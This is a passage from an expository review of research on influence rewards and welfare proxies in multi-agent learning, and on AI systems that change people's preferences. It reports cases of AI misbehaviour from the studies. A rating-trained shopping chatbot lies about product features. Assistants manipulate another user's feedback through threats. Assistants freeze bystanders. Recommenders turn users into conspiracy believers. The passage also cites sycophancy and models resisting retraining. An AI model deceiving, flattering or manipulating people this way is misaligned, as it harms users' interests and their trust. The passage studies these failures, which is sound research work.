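| Inequity-averse | Own reward model | 17.0 / −1.0 | 1,353 / 252 | 271 / 0.3 |

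Agents can learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of the estimates, because the methods also differ in other ways. The prosocial agents with their own reward models used the estimates to weight their learning, while those with true rewards added the other agents' rewards to their own. When Mohamed and colleagues added the estimates to the reward instead, the Cleanup total was 1,512 and the poorest agent again got nothing, nearly the same result as with true rewards. In Cleanup, the estimates were therefore a good substitute for true rewards, and the poorest agent gained because the estimates were used to weight learning rather than added to the reward.

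The same substitution failed in the other two games. In Escape Room, the agents scored zero. They had never reached an open door, so their models had no data on its value and could not detect the benefit to others. In Harvest, the average total fell to −1,604, and results varied enormously between runs. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the poor estimates to a model that relied on image features not trained to detect rewards, and to the 50-point beam penalty, which dominated what the model learned.

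The results for inequity-averse agents are harder to interpret. Those with their own reward models also had the look-ahead, which doubled their total in Cleanup with five agents. But with seven agents, they scored 1,069 without it and 1,006 with it, while agents with true rewards scored 345. The groups also used different penalty weights. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make momentary gaps look too large, but they have not isolated the cause.

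Here too, cooperation did not benefit everyone. In Harvest, the poorest selfish agent did better than the poorest agent in any of the four social groups in the table. The poorest agent in a control group, whose agents only rescaled their own rewards, did better still, at 31. In Escape Room, the same three agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues reduced this problem by having each agent record everyone's estimated returns across episodes and discount its own gains when it had been ahead. For inequity-averse agents, this raised the poorest agent's return from −1 to 1.27 and lowered the total from 17 to 13.1.

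### Where the self-referenced estimate breaks down

In another test, each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window around itself, and inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead earned nothing in Cleanup. The look-ahead caused this failure. Removing it raised the total to 111, and adding it to agents with true rewards lowered their total from 573 to zero. The reward estimates were still accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. But each agent was applying its value function to a window from a part of the map where it had never learned to estimate value, so it reacted to welfare gaps that did not exist. Agents that used the estimates only to weight their learning still scored about 1,280.

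This failure matters for value influence, which requires an estimate of B's expected return as well as its current reward. A model can recognise almost perfectly when B has eaten an apple and still be useless at predicting how many more B will get.

Mohamed and colleagues also gave two of the five Cleanup agents 2 points per apple instead of 1. The others could not detect the difference because each valued every apple at what it would have earned itself. Yet the poorest agent scored higher in groups that used their own reward models than in groups with true rewards (101 points versus 1 for prosocial agents, and 224 versus 117 for inequity-averse agents).

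The test was too easy to show that the method works when agents have different preferences. All the agents still liked apples, and those that got twice the reward per apple ate about as many as the others in every group, even when the agents could see the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues say that the method cannot handle agents rewarded for entirely different events.

The gate gives an example of such a difference. Suppose A would earn 10 on the left and nothing on the right, while B's rewards are the reverse. Under A's model, B's expected return is then 1 after Open and 9 after Block. The true values are 9 and 1, so the error is −8 after Open and +8 after Block. Because of this difference of 16, A earns more of the supposed welfare reward by keeping B out.

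An influencer can also fail to notice a harm it has never suffered. Mohamed and colleagues train the reward model only on the influencer's own rewards, so the influencer can't raise the social term by directly altering the model. But the influencer still chooses what it experiences. If it has never been locked out of anything, its model has no examples showing that being locked out is bad.

### Inferring welfare from behaviour

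B's choices are evidence of what B wants, regardless of what A wants. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour, usually assuming that the agent chooses reasonably well. If B goes right whenever the gate is open, it probably values the right side more. But an influence reward gives A an incentive to change B's behaviour, and therefore the evidence about B's welfare.

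Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, studied a related problem. In their setting, AI assistants learn what people want by watching them, so one assistant may try to manipulate another assistant's user. Ward (2022), in an online summary with the same title, defines the terms by what happens to the target's utility, meaning how well the target does by its own preferences:

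- An agent has an **influence incentive** over another's action if, when everyone is playing their best strategy, that action would have been different had the agent not played its own best strategy.
- This is a **manipulation incentive** if the influence leaves the target with lower utility.
- It is a **cooperation incentive** if the influence leaves the target better off.

Under these definitions, A has a manipulation incentive if it protects its apples by blocking the gate, even if it deceives nobody. A lie that made B better off would count as cooperation. The definitions therefore classify influence the same way a benefit condition does, and applying them requires the same baseline and knowledge of the target's true utility.

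Ward also proves that manipulation can make this utility impossible to infer. Suppose a manipulator can make a target T follow any policy, and let m(T) be the policy that observers see. If the manipulator doesn't care which targets follow which policies, m(T) is the same whatever T is like, so observers can't learn anything about T's reward function from it.

The result follows because observers see only m(T), which, by the second assumption, does not change when T's reward function changes. What they see therefore does not depend on what T wants. In the gate example, if A can send B left every time, B goes left whether the right side is worth 10, 0 or −10 to it.

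If the manipulator cares which targets follow which policies, an observer can still learn something about the targets' preferences. For instance, it may be easier to push a target towards something it already likes, and an observer who knows this can infer some of what the target likes from the policy it ends up following.

Ward adds that the problem arises even without manipulation if the observer can't tell whether any has occurred. But an observer who merely suspects manipulation loses only some of the information in B's choice. Suppose the observer initially thinks B is equally likely to prefer either side, and that a free B goes to its preferred side nine times in ten. Seeing B go left then raises the probability that B prefers left to 90 per cent. If there is also an even chance that A forced B left, the probability rises only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.55), or 63 per cent.

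An influencer can exploit a careless estimator without any special power over B. If A blocks the gate, B goes left nine times in ten. An estimator that ignores the gate will conclude that B prefers the left side, and may then credit A with helping B to get there. (A could also change what B actually prefers, which raises a different problem.)

### A proposed remedy and an objection

Ward and colleagues propose giving each assistant a shared value prior, the assumption that different people want similar things. Another person's choices are then evidence about the assistant's own user, so the assistant has a reason to observe that person's honest choices instead of interfering with them.

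Their example has two people, each with an AI assistant that can make either 90 doses of one vaccine or 50 doses of each of two vaccines. A person who puts weight θ on type 1 and 1 − θ on type 2 values the outcome at

θ × doses of type 1 + (1 − θ) × doses of type 2

Each assistant has to learn its user's preferences, θ, from what the people report. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the other assistant's user withholds honest feedback, and that user's best response is to give in.

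With the shared value prior, the threatening assistant assumes that the two people's values of θ differ by less than 1/18. Making 90 doses of type 1 is worth 90θ and making 50 of each type is worth 50, so making only type 1 is better only if θ is above 5/9, which is 1/18 above 1/2. If the two people say they prefer different types, one θ is above 1/2 and the other is below it. Since they differ by less than 1/18, neither is far enough from 1/2 for a single type to be the better choice. The other person's honest answer is therefore useful to the assistant, and the threat would destroy that information.

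Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Ward's summary that this is a temporary solution at best. Once the assistant has learned all it can about its own reward, watching the other person is no longer useful and manipulation becomes attractive again. Shah was also wary of building in an assumption that may be false, especially for a temporary benefit.

Ward agreed that both problems were real and was unsure about endorsing the prior. In reply, Ward suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for example by modelling people as unsure of their own preferences or as changing them over time. Ward still thought that assumptions that encourage cooperation in training were the right type of solution, but had struggled to think of a more robust one.

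The objection is even stronger for influence rewards. An agent in Cleanup or at the gate receives its own reward directly, so it learns nothing about that reward from watching B. The shared value prior therefore gives it no reason to leave B alone, even at the start.

### Counting the other agent's choices

An agent can keep B's options open without knowing what B wants. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) reward a helper for increasing the number of future states that another agent, the leader, can reach. They argue that having many reachable states is useful for most goals, although it can't be best for all of them.

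They measure choice in three ways:

- **Discrete choice** is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps.
- **Entropic choice** is the entropy, or spread, of the leader's possible states after n steps. It takes account of how likely each state is.
- **Immediate choice** looks only one step ahead and uses the entropy of the leader's next action, −Σ π(b | s) ln π(b | s), summed over the leader's actions b.

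The helper learns to maximise the discounted sum of one of these measures. The first two require predicting where the leader could go, and immediate choice requires the probabilities of the leader's actions. None requires knowing the leader's reward.

In one grid experiment, a leader could reach an apple only if a helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to do this. In a second grid, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. Far-sighted helpers kept out of the way. But some helpers that counted the leader's choices over only a few steps blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few places to go in a dead end. This preserved the leader's short-term options but kept it from the apple, which was its only goal.

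The method did well in two larger games. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice earned the leader about as much as a helper that received the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded a leader from its pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers were rewarded for its immediate choice than when they received its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the choice reward was easier to learn from because it arrived at every step, while the leader's reward changed only when a pursuer caught the leader.

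These results relied on more information than an outside observer would have. In both larger games, the researchers computed the reward directly from the leader's policy instead of estimating it from observations. They also trained the leader first and then froze its policy, so the leader was competent at its task and could not change in response to the helper.

At the gate, immediate choice can't distinguish helping from harming, because B is equally predictable after Open and after Block, with an entropy of 0.325 nats in both cases. The entropy would rise to 0.500 if A left the gate unattended, although B's expected return would then be 8 instead of 9. It would reach its maximum of 0.693 if A made B equally likely to go either way, which would give B an expected return of 5. A can therefore raise this measure by making B's behaviour less predictable. Discrete choice can't distinguish helping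 from harming either, because B has some chance of reaching both sides whatever A does.

Empowerment avoids part of this problem by counting only the variety that B's own actions produce. An agent moved at random by outside forces would have varied futures but little empowerment. Shah and colleagues tested empowerment on two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. When one pendulum acted to maximise the other's empowerment, the other swung upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

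But control over one's future need not be worth much, and increasing one agent's control can harm others. Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock in which every other member acted to maximise one agent's empowerment. That agent moved against the flock, while the others lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction.

### When helping one agent disempowers another

A welfare proxy covers only the agents its designer includes. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to an agent who is left out. They simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, which moved once they reached it. The assistant was rewarded only for helping the user.

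They measured the effect on the bystander as

disempowerment = E(reference) − E(trained assistant)

where E is the bystander's empowerment, looking three steps ahead and adding up over the episode. The reference was an assistant that acted at random. The researchers trained assistants with two objectives. One was to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other was to infer the user's goal and help reach it. For each level of ability they generated 100 layouts.

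| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The figures give the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander. Neither objective rewarded harm. In some layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In others, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner.

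The 96 per cent figure came from assistants that repeatedly froze the bystander when it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. Assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because their calculations already included a bystander that moved at random. Greater ability therefore improved or worsened outcomes depending on the assistant's objective.

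These rates depend on the baseline. An assistant that leaves a trapped bystander in its corner counts as disempowering the bystander only when compared with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. With an inaction baseline, the same behaviour counts as no loss, because the bystander would have stayed trapped anyway.

The obvious correction is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's reward, although this, like a prosocial reward, lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. Yang and colleagues tried it in 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The combined reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward.

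### Asking people how satisfied they are

The closest equivalent to reading a person's reward is asking them for a rating. Developers train chatbots on these ratings, and a chatbot can raise them by changing what people believe about their situation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to advise customers in a simulated shop and measured both the ratings and the outcomes for customers.

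Each customer wanted a product with a certain feature and had three to choose from. The chatbot could see the details of all three, but the customer had to ask. A larger language model played the customers, who chose a product or bought nothing. The researchers scored the true utility of each decision as

- 0 if the customer bought nothing,
- −1 if the product lacked the required feature,
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

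When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. The average customer would have been better off buying nothing, so the chatbot did harm even compared with an inaction baseline. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot said that two of the products had it when none did.

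These ratings measured what customers expected to get, and the chatbot controlled those expectations. In the notation of the gate, e(a) was large exactly when the chatbot lied. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated each purchase and its outcome before asking for the rating. With this hindsight feedback, true utility rose during training and ended above zero, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. In a separate study, human participants made better decisions and were more satisfied when they used chatbots trained with hindsight rather than on immediate ratings.

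Signals from real products have similar limits. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts how often users will give a chatbot's replies a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate, and these reactions were associated with users staying longer. The researchers warn against using the model alone because it mainly captures positive tone, so they combine it with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

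People may also prefer the system that harms them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found lasting social effects from chatbots that flatter and agree with their users, even for the median user. Offering neutral and challenging chatbots alongside the sycophantic ones did not reduce the preference for sycophancy. A designer who measured welfare by that preference would reward the chatbot for flattery.

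Hindsight feedback helps because the chatbot's words can't alter the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulation can contain mistakes without giving the chatbot a reason to lie about them. But the chatbot still influences which product the customer buys, and the simulation's mistakes may differ between products. If the simulation overrates one brand, the chatbot can get higher ratings by recommending it.

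## Benefit when the influence changes what the other agent wants

A benefit condition needs a standard for which outcomes are better for the influenced agent, and some influence changes that standard. For example, a simulated purchase can show whether a customer who wanted 8K resolution got it, but it can't show whether the customer benefited if the chatbot talked them out of wanting 8K.

Suppose A blocks the gate so often that B comes to prefer the left side. Going left is now worth 10 to B and going right 0. B still goes left nine times in ten when A blocks. By B's original preferences, blocking gives B an expected return of 1, compared with 9 for opening. By B's new preferences, blocking gives 9 and opening gives 1. Better information about B can't settle which comparison to use, because both are correct.

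### Decision processes with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. The dynamic version has a family of them, R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change the state of the world, s, and also θ:

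T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a leads to the new state s′ and the new θ′. The process is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under every θ that the person could come to have. Treating θ as part of the state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the designer must still choose which θ to evaluate each step with.

Their main example is Bob, who uses an AI system that can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. If it shows him the content, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original preferences at the next step. His reward for each action depends on his preferences:

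| Bob's preferences | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Altered | −100 | 100 |

Over five steps, the totals depend on which preferences the designer uses:

| Preferences used to evaluate each step | Nothing throughout | Conspiracy content throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 50 | −500 |
| Current | 50 | 300 |
| Final | 50 | 500 |
| Natural (what Bob would want without the system) | 50 | −500 |

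A system that maximises Bob's reward as measured by his initial or natural preferences leaves him alone, while one that uses his current or final preferences turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

### Current and final preferences

The total of 300 for current preferences comes from a loss of 100 in the first step, while Bob still has his original preferences, and a gain of 100 in each of the four steps after that. Over two steps, the content would earn 0 and doing nothing would earn 20. Over three or more steps, the content would earn more than doing nothing.

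A stronger initial objection only delays this. If the first exposure took 10,000 points from Bob instead of 100, showing the content would still give a higher total after 113 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for preference changes that are certain and irreversible. If the altered preferences allow a higher average reward per step than the person could get without the change, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change.

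Maximising reward under current preferences can even favour influence that the person opposes both before and after it. In another example, doing nothing scores 5 points more than influence under both the original and the altered preferences, but every option scores 20 points more under the altered ones. A system that maximises current reward then influences the person at every step except the last, because it gains by making the person easier to please.

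Judging benefit by the agent's final preferences removes even the objection at the first step. This standard resembles a test that economist Richard Thaler and legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. A nudge passes if the person would approve of it afterwards, on full reflection. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes someone who prefers to stay childless until the government nudges them into adopting. They bond with the child and are glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, but only because it changed the values they use to judge it.

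Chatbots trained on ratings of finished replies have a similar incentive, which Carroll and colleagues suggest may explain their flattery.

### Initial and natural preferences

Judging influence by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if those preferences are worth protecting. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, a system that serves his initial preferences will keep showing him conspiracy content. Even if he changed his mind, the system would try to change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also imagine a therapy chatbot that encourages a user's unhealthy patterns of thought because the user endorsed them at the start. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) also notes that people's values develop with experience and that philosophers have independent arguments against freezing them.

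Using natural preferences avoids some of this. Without the system, Bob would return to his original preferences after one step, so a system that uses natural preferences soon leaves him alone. But it has no reason to help him become wiser than he would have been without it.

Both standards can also lead someone into a life they then dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he doesn't pursue it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and loses 10 points per step by his new preferences.

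An assistant that maximises Derek's reward as judged by his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one. Using his natural preferences gives the same result, because he would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing. So a system that ignores changes in someone's preferences can still cause those changes. Judging reward by current preferences would have protected Derek, although it led to the bad outcome for Bob.

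### Comparing eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what a system would do under each objective in the cases of Bob, Derek and a third person, Diana. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she wants the nudges. "Influence" means showing Bob the content, encouraging Derek to write or nudging Diana.

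| Objective | Preferences used to evaluate each step | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Current | Influence | Nothing | Influence |
| Final reward | Final | Influence | Influence until the last step | Influence |
| Initial reward | Initial | Nothing | Influence | Nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Natural | Nothing | Influence | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current, but the system must not change how they evolve | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
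| Myopic reward | Current, looking only one step ahead | Nothing | Influence | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen by the designer | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All sets the person could come to have | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Diana's rewards and the effects of each action on her preferences are identical to Bob's. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want the system to convert Bob. If they are right in both cases, no rule based only on rewards and transitions can give the right answer in both. A correct rule would also need other information, such as how the preferences changed or why one set deserves more trust.

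Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it.

### Unambiguous desirability

Instead of choosing one set of preferences, a designer can require that a policy do no harm by any of them. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

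EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward for the episode, calculated using preferences θ throughout. A set of preferences is reachable if some policy could lead the person to have it.

This is the strictest form of benefit condition, because a policy fails if it does worse than inaction when judged by any reachable set of preferences. If the system shows Bob the content at k of H steps, his total by his original preferences is 10H − 110k, compared with 10H for inaction. Showing him the content even once therefore fails the test, however much he might enjoy it later.

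The idea comes partly from the ethics of nudging. Pettigrew considers testing a nudge by whether people would approve of it both before and after, but argues that this test fails in some cases. In Pettigrew's own proposal, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, the person also judges the nudge at both times, but each judgement is based partly on what they value at other times. Unambiguous desirability extends the check to every set of preferences the person could come to have, including sets they never have.

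The rule has a practical advantage over adding up rewards because it never compares rewards under one set of preferences with rewards under another. If the altered Bob's rewards were three times as large, the same policies would pass. However, like the loss-only rule in *Be Considerate*, it has a loophole because a later gain can make up for an earlier harm.

### Why inaction may be the only option

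Inaction always passes, because it ties with itself. Other policies may all fail, even one that would clearly help. At the gate, suppose again that A could lead B to prefer the left side. B goes right eight times in ten if A leaves the gate unattended, so the expected returns are:

| B's preferences | Inaction | Open | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: right is worth 10, left 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Altered: left is worth 10, right 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

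Block fails by B's original preferences and Open fails by the altered ones, so A can do no better than leave the gate alone. But Open fails because of a preference for the left side that B would develop only if A behaved badly. If A always opened the gate, B would never develop that preference.

The same thing happens whenever A could reverse B's preferences. Let −R be the reward function that gives the opposite of every reward in R. If both are reachable, a policy π must satisfy

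EU(π) ≥ EU(inaction) and −EU(π) ≥ −EU(inaction)

where EU is the expected total under R. Both conditions hold only if EU(π) equals EU(inaction). A therefore can't improve B's expected return by B's original preferences at all.

The rule is more useful when the sets of preferences disagree less. If the altered B valued both sides at 10, every option would be worth 10 by the altered preferences and Open would pass. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to choose either career. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher disagree about which career is better, but they all consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so both forms of persuasion pass.

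Inaction passes here too, so Carroll and colleagues add a second requirement, Pareto efficiency. It rules out a passing policy if another passing policy is better by at least one set of preferences and no worse by the others. The combined rule, ParetoUD, requires the system to help Taylor but doesn't determine which career to encourage. If the system breaks the tie arbitrarily, it makes a large decision about Taylor's life for no reason Taylor would recognise. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later work could use voting or fairness rules to choose among the efficient policies.

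Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Designers must either accept a rule that may recommend inaction or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. If no helpful action passes the rule, they say, that may be a reason to reconsider building the system. Their small, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a complete theory of what helping means.

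### Replies and extensions

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that ParetoUD is likely to recommend inaction in most real situations, and that some influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good. Taylor's case shows that ParetoUD doesn't always recommend inaction, but the objection is strong for systems that interact with people for years and could change them in many ways.

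They propose maximising an estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to limits on how the system may change that person. They call these limits meta-preferences. One is inner coherence, which penalises conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values:

J = Σ D(θₜ, sₜ), summed over time

D measures how strongly those layers disagree at time t in the current situation, sₜ. For example, a person who works long hours to support a family may find that the work harms family life. An assistant could reduce the conflict by helping them change their working hours.

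Coherence alone would not protect Bob, because a system could also reduce the conflict by changing him until his wants, identity and values all favoured conspiracy content. Kanwal and Tran's framework therefore also limits how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. They present the framework as a sketch for others to develop and don't test it. Someone would still have to decide where to set the limits.

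Other recent work looks at how a change in preferences came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that when people's moral judgements shift over time, the later judgements may deserve less weight if people had stopped considering all the information, or more weight if their views had become better formed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests asking whether people understand the relevant consequences and can still revise their aims, as well as whether they get what they appear to want. These criteria could separate Bob from Diana, but a designer would have to measure much more than rewards. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) notes that distinguishing legitimate change from undue influence is still hard in practice.

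### When the problem arises between artificial agents

The problem doesn't arise when the influenced agent has a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process is a dynamic one with only one reward function and is therefore never normatively ambiguous. An influencer in Cleanup can change where another agent goes and what it learns, but an apple is still worth one point to that agent.

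A designer can still bring the problem back by choosing a measure of welfare that the influencer can change. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, agents learn to reward one another. Suppose A gives B 12 points for going left, and B learns to go left every time. B's total return is then 12, more than the 9 it could expect from an open gate, but B earns nothing from the task itself. If the benefit condition used total reward, A would get credit for helping B. Using only extrinsic reward avoids this, because it excludes the points A gives.

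Benefit is harder to judge when an agent develops preferences through experience. Carroll and colleagues describe a partner in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, that enjoys a job more after doing it. The partner earns an extra θ points for each onion it puts in a pot and 1 − θ for each finished soup it delivers. Each onion moves θ halfway to 1, and each delivery halves θ. A soup takes three onions but only one delivery.

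If the partner starts at θ = 0, it enjoys only deliveries. A robot that maximises the partner's current reward has an incentive to block the plates until the partner switches to onions, because onions offer more chances to earn the extra reward. Once θ is close to 1, the partner earns almost 3 extra points per soup instead of 1, though its original preferences would give it no extra points for handling onions. A robot that serves the initial preferences has the opposite incentive, to stop the partner from ever trying onions, so either standard can reward blocking.

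The designer may be able to avoid this problem when the influenced agent learns its rewards from people. If A misleads an assistant about what its user wants, the assistant may count the result as a success, but the designer can judge it by the user's preferences. This works only while those preferences stay fixed. If A can also change what the user wants, the designer has the same problem with the user as with Bob.

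Retraining makes an agent's preferences even less settled. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes evidence that language models resist later training and drift back towards tendencies they learned earlier. A model's preferences just after retraining may therefore differ from the ones it ends up with.

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, propose tests of whether an artificial agent's goals are its own. The tests would check whether the agent keeps its commitments when doing so is disadvantageous and when it has no current instruction to, and whether it revises them in response to reasons. A designer could use these tests to give less weight to goals that someone had simply put in place of the agent's earlier ones, although the tests have only been proposed.

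Unambiguous desirability is little help with agents that others can retrain. If A can't change B's preferences, B's original preferences are the only reachable ones, and A may open the gate. But if A has access to B's training and could reverse those preferences, opening the gate fails the test, even if A never uses that access. The more A could change what B wants, the less A may do for B, unless the designer excludes some of the possible changes from the test.

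## Consent and the freedom to refuse

A designer who can't determine which outcomes are better for B can leave the question to B. Under a rule modelled on consent, A's influence is acceptable only if B had a say in it. Such rules take three forms, which differ in how much of a choice B really makes.

| Form | Influence is acceptable if | What A or the designer must know about B |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to ignore | B could have disregarded it at no cost | Nothing |
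| Acceptance in advance | B accepted the terms before they took effect | Nothing if B answers for itself, B's expected returns if A has to predict the answer |
| Hypothetical consent | B would have agreed if free and well informed | What B values, what B believes and how B would decide |

If B can really refuse, nobody has to estimate its welfare, and A has no welfare proxy to exploit. At the gate, B can't refuse anything, because a blocked gate affects B whether or not B agrees to it.

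### Messages that a listener can ignore

Jaques and colleagues accepted that an agent might harm others by influencing them through its actions, but argued that nothing forces a listener to act on a message. If the listener learns its actions only from extrinsic reward, it will change its plans after a message only when doing so helps it get more of that reward.

The experiment used the games Cleanup and Harvest. At every step each agent sent one symbol, which the others saw at the next step. The symbols had no built-in meaning. Each agent learned one policy for acting and another for choosing symbols. Extrinsic reward alone trained the acting policy, while the symbol policy also received an influence reward, based on how far the symbol had shifted each listener's next action. In a control group, extrinsic reward alone trained both policies.

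In both games, the agents with the influence reward learned faster than the control group and collected more reward for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the symbol policy on influence alone. Influence was also rare, exceeding its average in fewer than one in ten steps. Jaques and colleagues take this as a sign that listeners responded only when doing so benefited them.

Their most direct evidence of benefit comes from 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. Agents that were influenced more by others also earned more extrinsic reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

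A short inequality supports the argument behind the experiment. Let m be the message B hears, b the action it takes and r its reward. Then

Σ P(m) max E[r | m, b] ≥ max E[r | b]

where the sum is over messages and each maximum is over B's actions. The left side is what B expects if it picks the best action after each message, and the right side is the best it can do without listening. B can always take the same action whatever it hears, so listening can't lower its expected reward. This assumes that B has learned what the messages mean, that A goes on using them in the same way, and that sending them changes nothing else in the game.

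### How much lying a listener will put up with

The inequality guarantees that B doesn't lose by listening, but B's gain can be very small. Suppose B has to pick left or right without seeing where a 10-point reward is, and the reward is on the right seven times in ten. A can see the reward and tells B the correct side with probability q, and the wrong side otherwise. If B ignores A and always goes right, it expects 7 points. If it does as A says, it expects 10q points, so it should listen whenever q is above 0.7.

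| How often A tells the truth | B's return if it listens | B's gain over ignoring A | A's average influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 3 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 9 | 2 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.673 |

The influence reward here compares B's response with B's average response over the messages it might have heard, and it goes up as A lies more. An honest A says "right" 70 per cent of the time, while an A that lies one time in four says it 60 per cent of the time. The lies make A's messages less predictable, and because B still follows them, B's behaviour depends even more on which message A sends. So influential messages have to be of some use to the listener, as Jaques and colleagues argue, but rewarding influence doesn't push A to make them as useful as it could.

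Jaques and colleagues limit their conclusion to agents that meet repeatedly, where a liar would lose its influence over time. They warn that it may not hold in one-shot encounters. With a discount factor of 0.99, an honest A in the example can expect future influence rewards totaling about 60, so it would be worse off if it told a lie that gained 2 points but permanently lost B's attention. At their last meeting, A has no future influence to lose, so the same lie leaves it better off. A listener that has finished training is vulnerable to lies at every meeting, because it can't stop trusting A unless it learned during training to watch for them.

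The correlations support the claim less than they appear to. If some of the 100 combinations trained better agents, those agents would probably both respond more to what others did and collect more apples, even if the messages were worthless. An agent that can already find apples may also be better able to act on a message about them. A more direct test would be to scramble the messages that a trained listener receives and measure how much reward it loses.

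### A speaker who controls what the listener knows

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a speaker that exploits a perfectly rational listener. The speaker is a professor who writes recommendation letters to a company. One student in three is strong, and the company can't tell which. It gains 1 point for hiring a strong student, loses 1 for hiring a weak one and gets 0 for hiring nobody. The professor gains 1 point for every student hired.

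Without letters, the company hires nobody, because most students are weak. With honest letters, it hires the strong ones, and each side averages 1/3 of a point per student. But the professor can do better by recommending every strong student and slightly fewer than half of the weak ones. If the professor recommends 45 per cent of the weak students, a recommended student is strong with probability 0.526, so the company should hire everyone the professor recommends. The professor then averages 0.633 points per student and the company 0.033.

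The company is free to ignore the letters, and it is right to read them, even though it gets only a tenth of what honest letters would have given it. It can also end up worse off than if the professor had stayed away. Suppose the company used to identify the strong students with its own test, and the professor persuades the university to abolish that test. The company's payoff drops from 0.333 to 0.033, but it will keep reading the letters because ignoring them would now leave it with nothing.

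### Obedience constraints

Information design is the branch of economics that studies how to influence people by choosing what to tell them. Its standard condition on the speaker is the obedience constraint, which says that a listener who understands how the speaker chooses its messages must do at least as well by following a recommendation as by doing anything else:

Σ P(s) φ(b | s) [ w(s, b) − w(s, b′) ] ≥ 0, summed over s

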